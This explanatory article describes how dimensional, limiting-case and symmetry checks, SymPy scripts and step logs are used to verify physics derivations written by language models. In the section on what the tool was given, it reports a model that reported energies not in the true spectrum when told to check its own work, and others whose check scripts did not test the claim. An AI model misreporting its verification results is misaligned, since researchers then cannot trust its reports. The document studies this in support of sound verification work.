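# Dimensional, limiting-case and symmetry checks on AI-written physics derivations

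## What the three checks are and what they can show

Dimensional, limiting-case and symmetry checks are quick tests that physicists apply to a formula before they rely on it. A dimensional check compares the units on the two sides of an equation. A limiting-case check puts in an extreme or special value for which the answer is already known. A symmetry check changes something that should make no difference, such as the order in which one names two identical particles. Each check usually takes minutes, and none requires knowing the right formula in advance. This makes them useful for homework and, more recently, for derivations written by language models. A physicist who asks a model for a derivation gets back several pages of fluent algebra with a formula at the end, and has to decide quickly whether to believe it. Redoing the algebra by hand would use up most of the time the model saved.

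Mathematicians and programmers can often use a proof checker or test suite to decide whether a result is correct. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* that this easy mechanical verification is one reason models have advanced so fast in mathematics and code. Results in theoretical physics are harder to check because physicists state their problems less formally, and whether a result holds may depend on its physical plausibility, its fit with established theory and, ultimately, experiment.

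Frontier models now get most well-posed calculations right. Liu and colleagues tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics, and twelve scored above 95%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicists at Yale repaired or removed the faulty questions in six physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol then scored 87.5% on the 54 research-level problems they kept from a set called CritPt, where its published score had been 32.3%. Models also work fast. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising one through a research paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. So there is more to check, most of it is correct, and the errors do not stand out. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that in mathematics papers, models rarely make surface mistakes, but a paper can read well and still contain a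 fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

### One example of each

The units, or dimensions, of a quantity are the powers of mass, length and time that make it up. A speed is a length divided by a time, so it cannot equal a length. Course notes from MIT (2017) use square brackets for "the units of" and state the rule as [F] = [f], meaning that a formula f can represent a quantity F only if the two have the same units. Terms that are added together must therefore share units, and anything inside a sine, an exponential or a logarithm must be a pure number. *Using Units, Limits, and Symmetries*, another set of course notes, gives the reader several formulas to test for the distance a daredevil flies from a cannon at speed v and angle θ, with g the acceleration due to gravity. The candidate 2v² cos θ fails because its units are square metres per square second, not metres. The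 candidate (2v²/g) sin g also fails, because g has units and so cannot be inside a sine.

For limiting cases, *Prompting Special-Case Analysis in Classical Mechanics*, a study of students' homework, describes a procedure in two steps. One restricts the parameters to a case where one knows the solution or can intuit it, and then judges the general answer against that case. A formula for a falling body with drag, for instance, must give free fall when the drag vanishes. Morin (2007), in *Strategies for Solving Problems*, takes a ball of mass m that starts from rest in air whose resistance is mαv, where α measures the strength of the drag. The velocity after a time t is

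v(t) = −(g/α)(1 − e^(−αt)),

with the minus sign in front meaning downward. When αt is very small, e^(−αt) is close to 1 − αt, the bracket shrinks to αt, the two α's cancel, and v ≈ −gt. That is free fall. When αt is very large the exponential dies away and v settles at −g/α, the speed at which drag balances weight. Now suppose that a model had lost the minus sign in the exponent. The units would still be right, but for small αt the formula would give v ≈ +gt, and the ball would fall upwards.

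A symmetry check tests whether a formula's result stays the same under a change that should not affect it. For example, the strength of the force between two identical particles must not depend on which one the physicist calls number one. The same holds for two bodies of different mass if one swaps the masses along with the labels. *Using Units, Limits, and Symmetries* uses this to reject a formula for the rate at which two bodies orbit each other, because the formula contains 2m₁ + m₂ and relabelling the bodies would change the predicted rate. A less obvious case is the bulge at the equator of a rotating star. An observer standing on their head sees the star turn the other way but sees the same bulge, so the bulge can depend on the square of the rotation rate but not on the rate itself or its cube. Gauge invariance, the requirement that a physical prediction not change when a redundant part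 of the description changes, is an important check of this kind in research.

The three checks catch different mistakes. Newton's law gives the gravitational attraction between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r as Gm₁m₂/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Four wrong versions of this formula appear below. For the limiting-case check, the force must go to zero when either mass does.

| Wrong formula | Units | Either mass goes to zero | Masses swapped |
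|---|---|---|---|
| Gm₁m₂/r | fails (an energy) | passes | passes |
| G(m₁ + m₂)²/r² | passes | fails | passes |
| Gm₁²m₂/[(m₁ + m₂)r²] | passes | passes | fails |
| 2Gm₁m₂/r² | passes | passes | passes |

The last formula is twice too large at every mass and every distance, and nothing in its row gives that away.

### Oracles, full and partial

Software testers have worked on a similar problem for decades. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. An answer key is an oracle, and benchmark builders usually have one. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), for example, grades research-level problems on their final answers alone. A physicist deriving a new result has no answer key. Testers have the same problem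 with large numerical simulations, which people run because they don't know the right output.

Testers can get around this with a partial oracle, which gives answers only for some inputs or some properties of the output. Metamorphic testing supplies many partial oracles. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) dates the method to a 1998 report by Chen and colleagues and explains it with a program that computes sines. Because sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), a tester who doesn't know the sine of 12 can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. Another example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If the network has no one-way links, swapping the start and destination must leave the length unchanged. Swapping m₁ and m₂ in a formula for a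 force is the same test, applied to a formula instead of a program.

The π − x test has the same weakness, since a program that returned twice the sine of every number would always pass it.

Physicists also use partial oracles in research, especially where they have no data. *DualityCert* (2026) describes a program that checks claims that two different quantum field theories describe the same physics at low energies. Among other things, it tests whether certain quantities computed for each theory match. Each test is exact and takes little enough computation to run thousands of times. Such tests can show that a result is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer.

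### Why a failure refutes and a pass does not

A correct formula must have matching units, so a formula whose units do not match is wrong. Matching units do not prove a formula correct, because infinitely many wrong formulas have them too. Limits and symmetries work the same way. According to Morin, a check can show that an answer is "definitely incorrect", but never that it is definitely correct.

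Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A properly applied units check is complete, since no correct formula fails it, but it is far from sound. The same is true of the other two checks, and of all three together, as the doubled force law showed.

A failed check refutes a derivation only if the check was properly applied. The verifier, meaning the person or program that checks the derivation, has to supply the expected behaviour in the limit and can be mistaken about it. *Using Units, Limits, and Symmetries* warns of paradoxes that arise when people wrongly convince themselves that an expression must behave in a certain way. A correct derivation can then fail the check, which is a false alarm.

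A pass still rules out some errors, and its value depends on how likely those errors were in the first place. If a model's usual mistake is to lose a factor of 2, matching units are no reassurance. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), which builds units and limiting cases into a physics course where students use AI agents, says that "these checks bound the space of undetected errors; they do not close it". It also points out that the agent often runs the checks itself, and the student then has to trust the agent's report of a pass as much as the original answer.

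A check on the final formula also does not test the derivation behind it. Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the reasoning behind correct answers supported them. On average across the 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers came with a derivation that did not support them, though several of the strongest models came close to zero. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was computing a number known as the central charge, which depends on a parameter λ. It wrote an expression that would make the central charge 2 whatever λ is, and then gave the correct formula, which varies with λ. Any check on the final answer would pass, but a reader who reused the steps for a similar problem would repeat the error.

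### Coherent errors, dimensionless factors and detection rates

Many slips make a derivation inconsistent. If a model flips a sign on one line but continues from the original version, the altered line no longer agrees with the next, and someone who compares them can find the break without understanding the physics. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) therefore considers randomly flipped signs too easy for tests in which researchers insert mistakes into sound papers. It recommends errors that are "algebraically self-consistent but physically wrong", such as a formula applied outside the range where it holds. A coherent error is a mistake of this kind, which leaves the derivation internally consistent, so the result still looks right and passes the usual checks.

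Models make such mistakes unprompted. Ansari and colleagues report that on a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6-Sol applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points in all four attempts. The rule holds for the fragments' positions at a single instant, but they can land at different times. Every later line can follow correctly from that step, and the answer will still have units of length, so it will pass a dimensional check.

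Better tools may shift the balance towards mistakes of this kind. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built on reproducing and extending published theoretical physics, compared 209 pairs of answers with and without tools. Calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. A computer algebra system does not detect a wrong starting point if the calculation that follows is correct. Not every conceptual error is coherent, though, and some fail a limiting-case check immediately.

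A dimensionless factor is a pure number, such as 2 or 4π, and a units check cannot detect an error in it. In Morin's example of a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, units alone require the frequency of oscillation to be C√(k/m), but one has to solve the problem to learn that C is 1. Units leave even more undetermined for a pendulum, because the size of the swing is an angle, which has no units, so an unknown function of that angle can multiply the answer. Liu and colleagues found an error of this type in a derivation by GPT-5.6-Terra. While calculating how strongly a massive particle interacts with itself, the model took the square of another particle's mass to be 4λ²v² instead of 2λ²v², where λ and v are constants of the theory. The algebra that followed was consistent with this mistake, which left the final formula wrong by a factor of √2.

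A check's detection rate, the share of wrong derivations that it flags, measures how good the check is. Software testers estimate the equivalent figure by mutation analysis, in which they put small faults into a working program and count how many the tests expose. Just and Schweiggert (2011), in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*, did this for partial oracles on an image-compression program. For the four wrong force laws in the table, each check has a detection rate of one in four, and the three together reach three in four. These rates depend on the errors chosen as well as on the checks. If the first three formulas were replaced with other multiples of the right answer, the rates would drop to zero. The errors that researchers plant may not resemble the ones a model makes by itself, and *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that inserted errors can be esoteric ones that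 would not arise in practice.

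## Preparing the derivation and checking it step by step

A model's derivation usually needs some preparation before anyone can check it. The verifier has to know what each symbol means and what units it has, which conventions apply, and where each approximation holds. Each step also has to include enough detail to be tested on its own. A model can write most of this out when asked, and the verifier then compares what the model wrote with the original problem.

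One example is the pressure of a gas on the wall of its container. This pressure is the force per unit area that the gas particles exert as they hit the wall. To keep the derivation short, suppose that every particle moves either straight towards the wall or straight away from it, and that all particles have the same speed.

### Symbols, conventions and regimes

The table of symbols comes first.

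| Symbol | Meaning | Units |
|---|---|---|
| m | mass of one particle | kg |
| v | speed of a particle, always positive | m/s |
| n | particles per unit volume in the body of the gas, moving in either direction | 1/m³ |
| P | pressure | kg/(m·s²) |

It is easy to leave the words "in either direction" out of the definition of n. *The molecular origin of hydrostatic pressure and the notion of flux*, a chapter of an online university text, begins with a beam in which every particle moves towards the wall, and finds a pressure of 2nmv². In a gas with the same n, half of the particles are moving away, and the pressure is nmv². Each formula is right for its own meaning of n, but a model that mixes the two meanings will be wrong by a factor of 2. A dimensional check won't catch this error, because both formulas have the units of pressure.

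Conventions cause the same trouble on a larger scale, because two correct derivations that follow different conventions can end in different formulas. In quantum field theory, some physicists count time as positive and space as negative when they compute distances in spacetime, and others do the opposite. They also differ on where to put the factors of 2π in a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) fixes both choices in its problems so that every valid derivation gives the same output. *Agentic Diagrammatica* (2026) points out that calculations in particle physics often chain dozens of operations under unwritten conventions, and gives the model tools with the conventions built in. A model may still depart from a written convention, but the verifier can notice when it does.

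Each approximation then needs a note saying when it holds. A particle that bounces off a wall of mass M, initially at rest, gives it a momentum of 2mMv/(m + M). If the wall is much heavier than the particle, M/(m + M) is close to 1 and the momentum is about 2mv. A wall as light as the particle would receive only mv. The note beside 2mv should therefore read "wall much heavier than particle", so that a verifier who later tests the formula with a very light wall knows that a failure there is not evidence of an error in the derivation.

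Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) gave their checking system the claim that the maximum of xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system tested both readings and left the choice to the author, because no calculation can show which one the author meant.

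### Writing out the steps

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that routinely does this preparation. Before deriving anything, the main model must record its interpretation of the problem, its definitions and conventions, and the domain where the result should hold. Every later step goes into a permanent log with a list of the earlier entries it relies on. A separate model can then check a single step, given only that step and its listed inputs. It restates the claim in its own words, checks whether the inputs support it, and tries to derive it another way or test it on special cases. If it rejects the step, the main model must redo everything that depended on it. The main model chooses which steps to send for this check, but another review covers the whole log at the end.

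For the gas, the steps are short. Both Encyclopédie environnement's *Understanding the law of perfect gases through the mechanics of molecules* and Busza, Cartwright and Guth (2003), in *Kinetic Theory and the Ideal Gas*, take essentially this route:

1. A particle arrives with momentum mv and leaves with the same amount in the opposite direction. The change is mv − (−mv), so the wall receives 2mv.
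2. In a short time Δt, only particles within a distance vΔt can reach the wall. In front of an area A they occupy a volume AvΔt, which contains nAvΔt particles. Half of these are moving away, so ½nAvΔt hit the wall. Dividing by A and Δt gives ½nv hits per unit area and time.
3. The pressure is the momentum per hit times the rate of hits: 2mv × ½nv = nmv².

Real particles move in all directions and at different speeds. Busza and colleagues account for this by averaging, which changes the result to ⅓nm⟨v²⟩, where v is now the full speed and the angle brackets mean the average over all particles.

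### Which check applies at which step

Each line of the gas derivation either equates two quantities or multiplies them, so the units can be checked at every line. Software can do this. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) recalculates the numbers and compares the units in every step of a model's solution, while a language model judges whether the step makes physical sense.

A verifier can use limits and symmetries only to check quantities whose behavior they can predict. The rate of hits, for example, must fall to zero if the particles stop moving or if there are none. A variable that the model introduced halfway through an integral often has no physical meaning, and so no known limit to compare it with. An intermediate line can also lack a symmetry that the final result has. Busza and colleagues write the pressure in terms of the velocity perpendicular to one wall, which singles out a direction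 even though a gas at rest has no preferred direction. The averaging then removes this dependence on direction. A verifier who required the earlier line to treat all directions alike would report an error where there is none.

The algebra between two lines needs a different test, substituting numbers. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) does this while the model is still writing. Its program picks out each mathematical claim and uses SymPy, a free computer algebra library, to evaluate both sides at sample values. The outcome is "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout", and only "fails" interrupts the model. A result of "holds" means only that the two sides agreed at the values tried.

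A verifier should keep unchecked steps separate from those that passed. *HELIOS* (2026), a system that plans spacecraft trajectories, normally has SymPy recompute the model's derivatives. In complicated cases such as solar sails, SymPy may run out of time, and the system then skips the check and relies on the model's derivation. The skipped checks are therefore on the longest expressions, where mistakes are easiest to make.

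### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose a model makes two mistakes in the gas derivation. It leaves out the particles' rebound, so it takes the momentum transferred in each hit to be mv. It also counts the half of the particles that are moving away, so it puts the rate of hits at nv. The two errors cancel, and the product is still nmv².

| Quantity | Correct | Faulty | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum per hit | 2mv | mv | kg·m/s |
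| Hits per unit area and time | ½nv | nv | 1/(m²·s) |
| Pressure if the particles bounce | nmv² | nmv² | kg/(m·s²) |
| Pressure if the wall absorbs them | ½nmv² | nmv² | kg/(m·s²) |

These are compensating mistakes, meaning that each step is wrong but the effects cancel in the final formula. No test of the formula for a bouncing gas can find them, because that formula is correct. The units are also right on every line, because both mistakes are factors of 2. An answer key would not help either. Liu and colleagues, for example, grade by extracting the final answer and testing whether it is equivalent to the reference, so the faulty derivation would get full marks.

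The mistakes show up in the last row. If the wall absorbs the particles, each one gives up only mv, and they arrive as often as before, so the pressure must be half that on a reflecting wall. The faulty derivation now has the right momentum per hit but still has twice the right number of hits, so its pressure is twice the correct value. You can see that something is wrong even without knowing the correct value, because the faulty steps give the same pressure whether the wall stops the particles or throws them back.

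This test works because it changes one of the faulty steps and leaves the other alone. If the model had halved every momentum by mistake, it would have used ½mv for the absorbing wall, and the errors would have cancelled again. A verifier who suspects compensating mistakes should therefore look for a change to the problem that affects as few steps as possible. It also helps to check intermediate quantities that have a physical meaning of their own. The rate of hits, for instance, is also the rate at which gas would escape through a small hole, and particles moving away from the hole cannot escape through it. A student who used the faulty rate of hits to calculate such a leak would get twice the true rate.

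### Wrong steps and right answers in a research calculation

Pozsgay and Vona (2026), in *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model*, saw something similar in research. They study spin chains, rows of tiny quantum magnets that influence their neighbours. The Bethe ansatz, a method from 1931, assumes a particular form for a chain's exact quantum states and reduces finding its energies to solving a set of equations. Pozsgay and Vona asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro to solve three chains with no published solutions. The models solved all three, but made some mistakes, which they corrected after the researchers pointed them out.

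The final equations were easy to check. For a short chain, a computer can find all the energies by exact diagonalisation, without the Bethe ansatz. Wrong Bethe equations almost always give wrong energies, so comparing a few randomly chosen solutions is usually enough. This check exposed a case in which the model had found equations for two particles and extended them to any number without checking that the method still applied.

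Intermediate formulas were sometimes wrong even when the final ones were right. One mistake may cancel another, or the model may write a line incorrectly and then continue from the correct version. The energies agree in both cases, so Pozsgay and Vona also checked the derivations themselves.

### A step-by-step verifier on TPBench

Checking each step by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. They had a model write 50 solutions to each of the harder problems and kept one solution from each group that gave the same numbers. They then used the same model as a verifier, which split each solution into steps, about eight on average, and wrote SymPy scripts to test 83% of the steps. The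 verifier checked each solution ten times. They chose the solution with the best average verdict and used a further comparison to break ties. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro follow.

| How the answer was chosen | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model's verdict without SymPy | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
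| Step-by-step verdict with SymPy | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| Ceiling: any of the 50 is right | 85.7% | 63.6% |

On the research-level problems, the SymPy verifier picked the right answer for six of the eleven. Choosing the most common answer got four right, and the most any selection method could have got was seven. The gain is large in percentage terms but amounts to only two problems. At Level 4, the verifier did no better than model-based checking without SymPy. The models tested also date from 2025, and current ones make fewer mistakes to begin with.

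One worked case, about how clumps of dark matter follow the overall density of matter, required an integral over part of a bell curve. The model's answer contained σ² where it should have had σ, the width of the curve. An ordinary unit check would have missed the error because σ is a pure number in this problem, but redoing the integral in SymPy revealed it. Several later steps still passed their checks because their algebra followed correctly from the wrong input. A pass on a step therefore means little until the steps it relies on have passed too, which is a good reason to list those steps.

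The verifier could not check general tensor calculations, common in general relativity, or advanced path integrals, common in quantum field theory, so it sometimes marked down correct steps that used them.

SymPy would not necessarily find the mistakes in the gas derivation either, since mv times nv does equal nmv². Each step needs its reasoning as well as its result. If the model writes only "momentum per hit: mv", SymPy has nothing to calculate, but if the model writes out the momentum before and after the bounce, SymPy can subtract one from the other and get 2mv.

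In one of three alternative prompts for judging solutions without SymPy, Gao and colleagues asked the model whether two major errors might have cancelled. TPBench grades only final answers, so the scores cannot show whether the model ever found such errors when asked.

### What the tool was given

In these systems, a language model writes the script that SymPy tests. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim in the text, the artefact that the tool runs, and the verdict it returns. The fidelity problem is that a good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact but does not ensure that the artefact matches the claim.

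In an example from Gao and colleagues, the verifier rejected a solution to a problem about particle production in an expanding universe because of one integral. But its script did not compute the integral. The model had supplied a formula for the value, and SymPy only extracted part of it. For another step, the script contained only the model's reasoning, written as comments, so there was no code to run.

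Translating a proof can also repair the mistake that the translation was meant to expose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT-6 a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original is 1. They then asked for the same argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof, although the written one was still wrong.

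The same could easily happen with the gas. A model asked to verify the faulty derivation might write a script that multiplies 2mv by ½nv, get nmv², and report that the derivation is correct.

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) found a related failure in a small mathematics test, where adding a checker did not improve accuracy. The checker passed all 42 of its own test cases, but the model being checked sent it the wrong subproblems, and the checker never received the final answer.

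Even a faithful script doesn't help if the model misreports its output. Pozsgay and Vona sometimes told the model to compare its energies with exact diagonalisation. It wrote and ran the scripts, but in some cases reported energies that were not in the spectrum. This happened only when the derivation contained a mistake that the correct energies would have revealed. After that, the researchers ran the diagonalisation in a separate program.

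Eigner and colleagues suggest several precautions. The verifier fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can replace a hard claim with an easier one. Someone then translates each script back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only", and compares it with the claim. Finally, the verifier changes one item and runs the check again. If a script for the gas still passes after the momentum per hit in the derivation changes from 2mv to 3mv, it was not testing that line. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many errors these precautions catch. In their system, one AI writes both the scripts and the back-translations, so it can misread a claim the same way each time. They therefore recommend repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer.

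## Checking units and dimensions

The dimensional check requires less judgement than the other two. Once a table lists the units of every symbol, the rest is arithmetic that a person or a short program can do.

### The rules

Write the units of each quantity as a list of exponents, one for each basic dimension. Mechanics needs three: mass, length and time, in that order here. A speed is then (0, 1, −1), and a force is (1, 1, −2). Mathematicians call such a list a vector. Problems that involve heat or electricity need more entries. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a program that searches for formulas to fit data, uses seven, one for each base unit of the SI system. The verifier then works through the formula from the innermost brackets outwards:

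1. Give each symbol its vector from the table, and give every pure number (0, 0, 0).
2. For a product, add the vectors. For a quotient, subtract them. For a power, multiply the vector by the power. A derivative with respect to x counts as a division by x, and an integral over x as a multiplication by x.
3. For a sum, a difference or an equation, require the same vector on both sides.
4. For an exponential, a logarithm, a sine or a similar function, require (0, 0, 0) inside. The result is also (0, 0, 0).

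The fourth rule follows from the third. The exponential e^x equals 1 + x + x²/2 + …, so if x were a length, the sum would add a number, a length and an area. In a difference such as ln p₁ − ln p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are pressures, the verifier should first combine the terms into ln(p₁/p₂), or a correct line will seem to fail the check.

The exponents need not be whole numbers. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) gives the example of a quantum wavefunction on a line, whose units are length to the power −1/2 because its square is a probability per unit length.

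The rules work because physics does not depend on the choice of units. Allen proves a version of this for a small programming language. If a program obeys the unit rules and contains no conversions or built-in units, then changing the size of a unit changes the output by exactly the factor that its units require. This suggests another way to run the check, useful when a model supplies code instead of a formula. The verifier runs the code once with every length in metres and once with every length in centimetres, then checks whether the two answers agree after conversion.

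### Water waves

Waves on water of depth h obey the formula

ω² = (gk + σk³/ρ) tanh(kh).

ω is the angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of crests that pass a fixed point each second, and k is the wavenumber, which is 2π divided by the distance between crests. Gravity produces the term gk, and surface tension produces σk³/ρ, which matters mainly for short ripples. The tanh function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, accounts for the effect of the bottom.

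| Symbol | Meaning | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | angular frequency | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| g | acceleration due to gravity | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| k | wavenumber | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| σ | surface tension (force per unit length) | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| ρ | density | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| h | depth | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The product kh has dimensions (0, −1, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0), so it is dimensionless and can be the argument of tanh. The gravity term has dimensions (0, 1, −2) + (0, −1, 0) = (0, 0, −2). In the surface-tension term, σ contributes (1, 0, −2), k³ contributes (0, −3, 0), and dividing by ρ subtracts (1, −3, 0), which also leaves (0, 0, −2). The two terms can therefore be added, and their sum has the dimensions of ω².

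If a model had written σk² instead of σk³, the term would have dimensions (0, 1, −2), which are those of an acceleration, and could not be added to gk. Several other errors in the same formula would pass the dimensional check.

| Slip | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| σk² instead of σk³ | fails: adds an acceleration to gk |
| tanh(h) instead of tanh(kh) | fails: a length inside the tanh |
| −σk³/ρ instead of +σk³/ρ | passes |
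| 2σk³/ρ instead of σk³/ρ | passes |
| g/h instead of gk | passes |
| tanh(kh) left out | passes |

The slips that pass the check can cause large errors. With the wrong sign, ω² is negative for ripples shorter than about 1.7 cm, which would mean that they do not oscillate at all. With the extra factor of 2, the frequency of ripples with crests 1 cm apart is about a third too high, while ocean waves are hardly affected. The slip g/h passes because k and 1/h are both inverse lengths and so have the same units.

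The centimetre test gives the same results. When the numerical values are converted from metres to centimetres, k is divided by 100, g and h are multiplied by 100, ρ is divided by a million and σ does not change. Both terms of the correct formula keep their values, but σk²/ρ becomes 100 times larger.

Exponent vectors show that a quantity is a length, but not whether its value is in metres or feet. Allen recalls the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, where ground software reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds although the specification called for newton-seconds. Both units have the vector (1, 1, −1), so a check on dimensions alone would have missed the mismatch. It would also have missed an error that a units checker found in a weather model, which converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. When a derivation ends in numbers, the verifier therefore has to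 check the units and conversion factors as well as the dimensions.

### How much the units leave open

The Buckingham π theorem gives exactly how much freedom a dimensional check leaves. The exponent vectors of a problem's n quantities form the columns of a matrix. The rank r of this matrix is the largest number of those vectors that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The theorem states that the n quantities form n − r independent dimensionless groups, and that any formula with consistent units can be written as a relation among those groups.

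The water-wave formula has six quantities, and the rank of their matrix is 3. That leaves 6 − 3 = 3 groups, for which one possible choice is

Π₁ = ω²/(gk), Π₂ = σk²/(ρg), Π₃ = kh.

To find such groups, one looks for powers of the quantities whose vectors add up to zero. This is a routine problem in linear algebra, and *AI Feynman* (2019), an early program for finding physics formulas in data, solved it automatically. Dividing the water-wave formula by gk turns it into

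Π₁ = (1 + Π₂) tanh Π₃.

The units require only that Π₁ = F(Π₂, Π₃), where F can be any function. The formula with the wrong sign has F = (1 − Π₂) tanh Π₃, and the one with g/h has F = (1/Π₃ + Π₂) tanh Π₃, so both pass. Apart from the choice of quantities, everything the derivation establishes is in F, which the dimensional check does not test.

A verifier can therefore count the groups first to judge how strongly a pass would support the formula. For long waves on deep water, surface tension and depth drop out, leaving only ω, g and k. None of them contains a mass, so the rank is 2, not 3, and there is one group. The units then fix the formula as ω² = Cgk, except for the number C. Strassler (2022), in *Dimensional Analysis*, works through a similar case, the time T that a planet takes to orbit a star of mass M at distance R. Together with Newton's constant G, that makes four quantities of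 rank 3, so GM must equal R³/T² times a pure number. That number is (2π)², or about 39.5.

Strassler, a physicist who uses unit mismatches to find errors in research and in students' work, adds that such numbers are usually not very far from 1. An unexplained factor of a million is therefore worth checking even when the units are correct. But this rule is too loose to detect a missing factor of 2, since it allows numbers as large as 39.5.

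At the other extreme, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, study an engineering problem in which the shape of a rough surface determines its drag on a flowing fluid. They describe the surface by seven quantities, three lengths and four pure numbers. The dimensional matrix has rank 1, so there are six dimensionless groups. A dimensional check can only detect a length that the model failed to divide by another length.

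Constants with unknown units weaken the check further. *Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization* (2020) compares two formulas for the gravitational force, h₁m₁m₂/r² and h₂m₁/m₂ + h₃m₂r. The second is nonsense, but both pass the check if the constants h₁, h₂ and h₃ may have any units. A model could also make the faulty σk²/ρ pass by multiplying it by "a constant α" and saying nothing more about α. Such constants belong in the table of symbols, with a note of where they come from.

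Many derivations begin by rescaling the variables, dividing each quantity by a typical value so that only pure numbers remain. Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023), in *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, point out that search programs which do this no longer have units to constrain them. In a derivation, the units therefore have to be checked before the rescaling and again after the model has undone it.

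### Natural units

Particle physicists usually work in natural units, where the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ both equal 1. Setting c = 1 gives length and time the same dimension, and setting ħ = 1 as well gives mass the dimension of inverse length. Only one independent dimension is left, so the textbook *Quantum Field Theory* gives the units of every quantity as a power of mass. That power is the quantity's mass exponent in ordinary units minus its length and time exponents.

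In natural units, where ħ = c = 1, the exponents of mass, length and time reduce to a single number, the mass exponent minus the other two. An energy, (1, 2, −2), becomes 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. A mass and a momentum also become 1, which is why *Dimensionally Constrained Symbolic Regression* (2011), an early attempt to build unit rules into equation search, allows a program to add all three. A speed becomes a pure number, so ½mv², ½mv and ½mv³ all pass as a kinetic energy. A check in kilograms, metres and seconds would reject the last two.

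Natural units weaken the check, as the water-wave example shows, although nobody derives water waves in them. The quantities ω, k and g all become a mass to the first power, so the check would accept g² or k² in place of gk. The rank of the matrix falls from 3 to 1, and the number of groups rises from three to five. The check still rejects the faulty σk², because σk²/ρ has one power of mass and ω² has two. Theorists who work on gravity often set G = 1 as well. No dimensions then remain, the rank is 0, and every formula passes, including the one with σk².

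To restore the constants, one multiplies by powers of ħ and c until the ordinary units match. For example, the factor e^(−mr) describes how a force weakens with distance r when a particle of mass m carries it. The exponent must be a pure number, but mr has the vector (1, 1, 0). Since ħ is (1, 2, −1) and c is (0, 1, −1), multiplying by ħ^x c^y adds (x, 2x + y, −x − y). The mass entry is zero when x = −1, and the length entry is then zero when y = 1. These values also make the time entry zero, so the exponent is −mcr/ħ.

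If a formula passed the check in natural units, its time entry will always come out right when the constants are restored, so restoring them cannot make the formula fail, even if it is wrong. For example, the false water-wave formula ω² = g² becomes ω² = g²/c², which has the correct units. The error shows only because the speed of light does not belong in a formula for slow waves on a pond. If G is also set to 1, there are three constants for the three entries (mass, length and time), so restoring them can correct the units of any formula.

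The exercise gives the verifier a list of the constants that appear, to compare with those the problem allows. A result of classical physics should contain no ħ, and a result for slow bodies should contain no c. Having the model keep ħ and c in its equations from the first line is safer still. If it then writes a mass where an inverse length belongs, the dimensions don't match and an ordinary dimensional check catches the error.

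### Counting powers of a coupling

A coupling is a number that sets the strength of an interaction, as electric charge does for electromagnetism. In natural units many couplings are pure numbers, so units do not limit the power to which they can be raised. Others have units. *Quantum Field Theory* shows that in a simple theory where particles meet three at a time, the coupling is a pure number in six spacetime dimensions. In the usual four it has units of mass, so it can enter a scattering probability only when divided by another mass or an energy.

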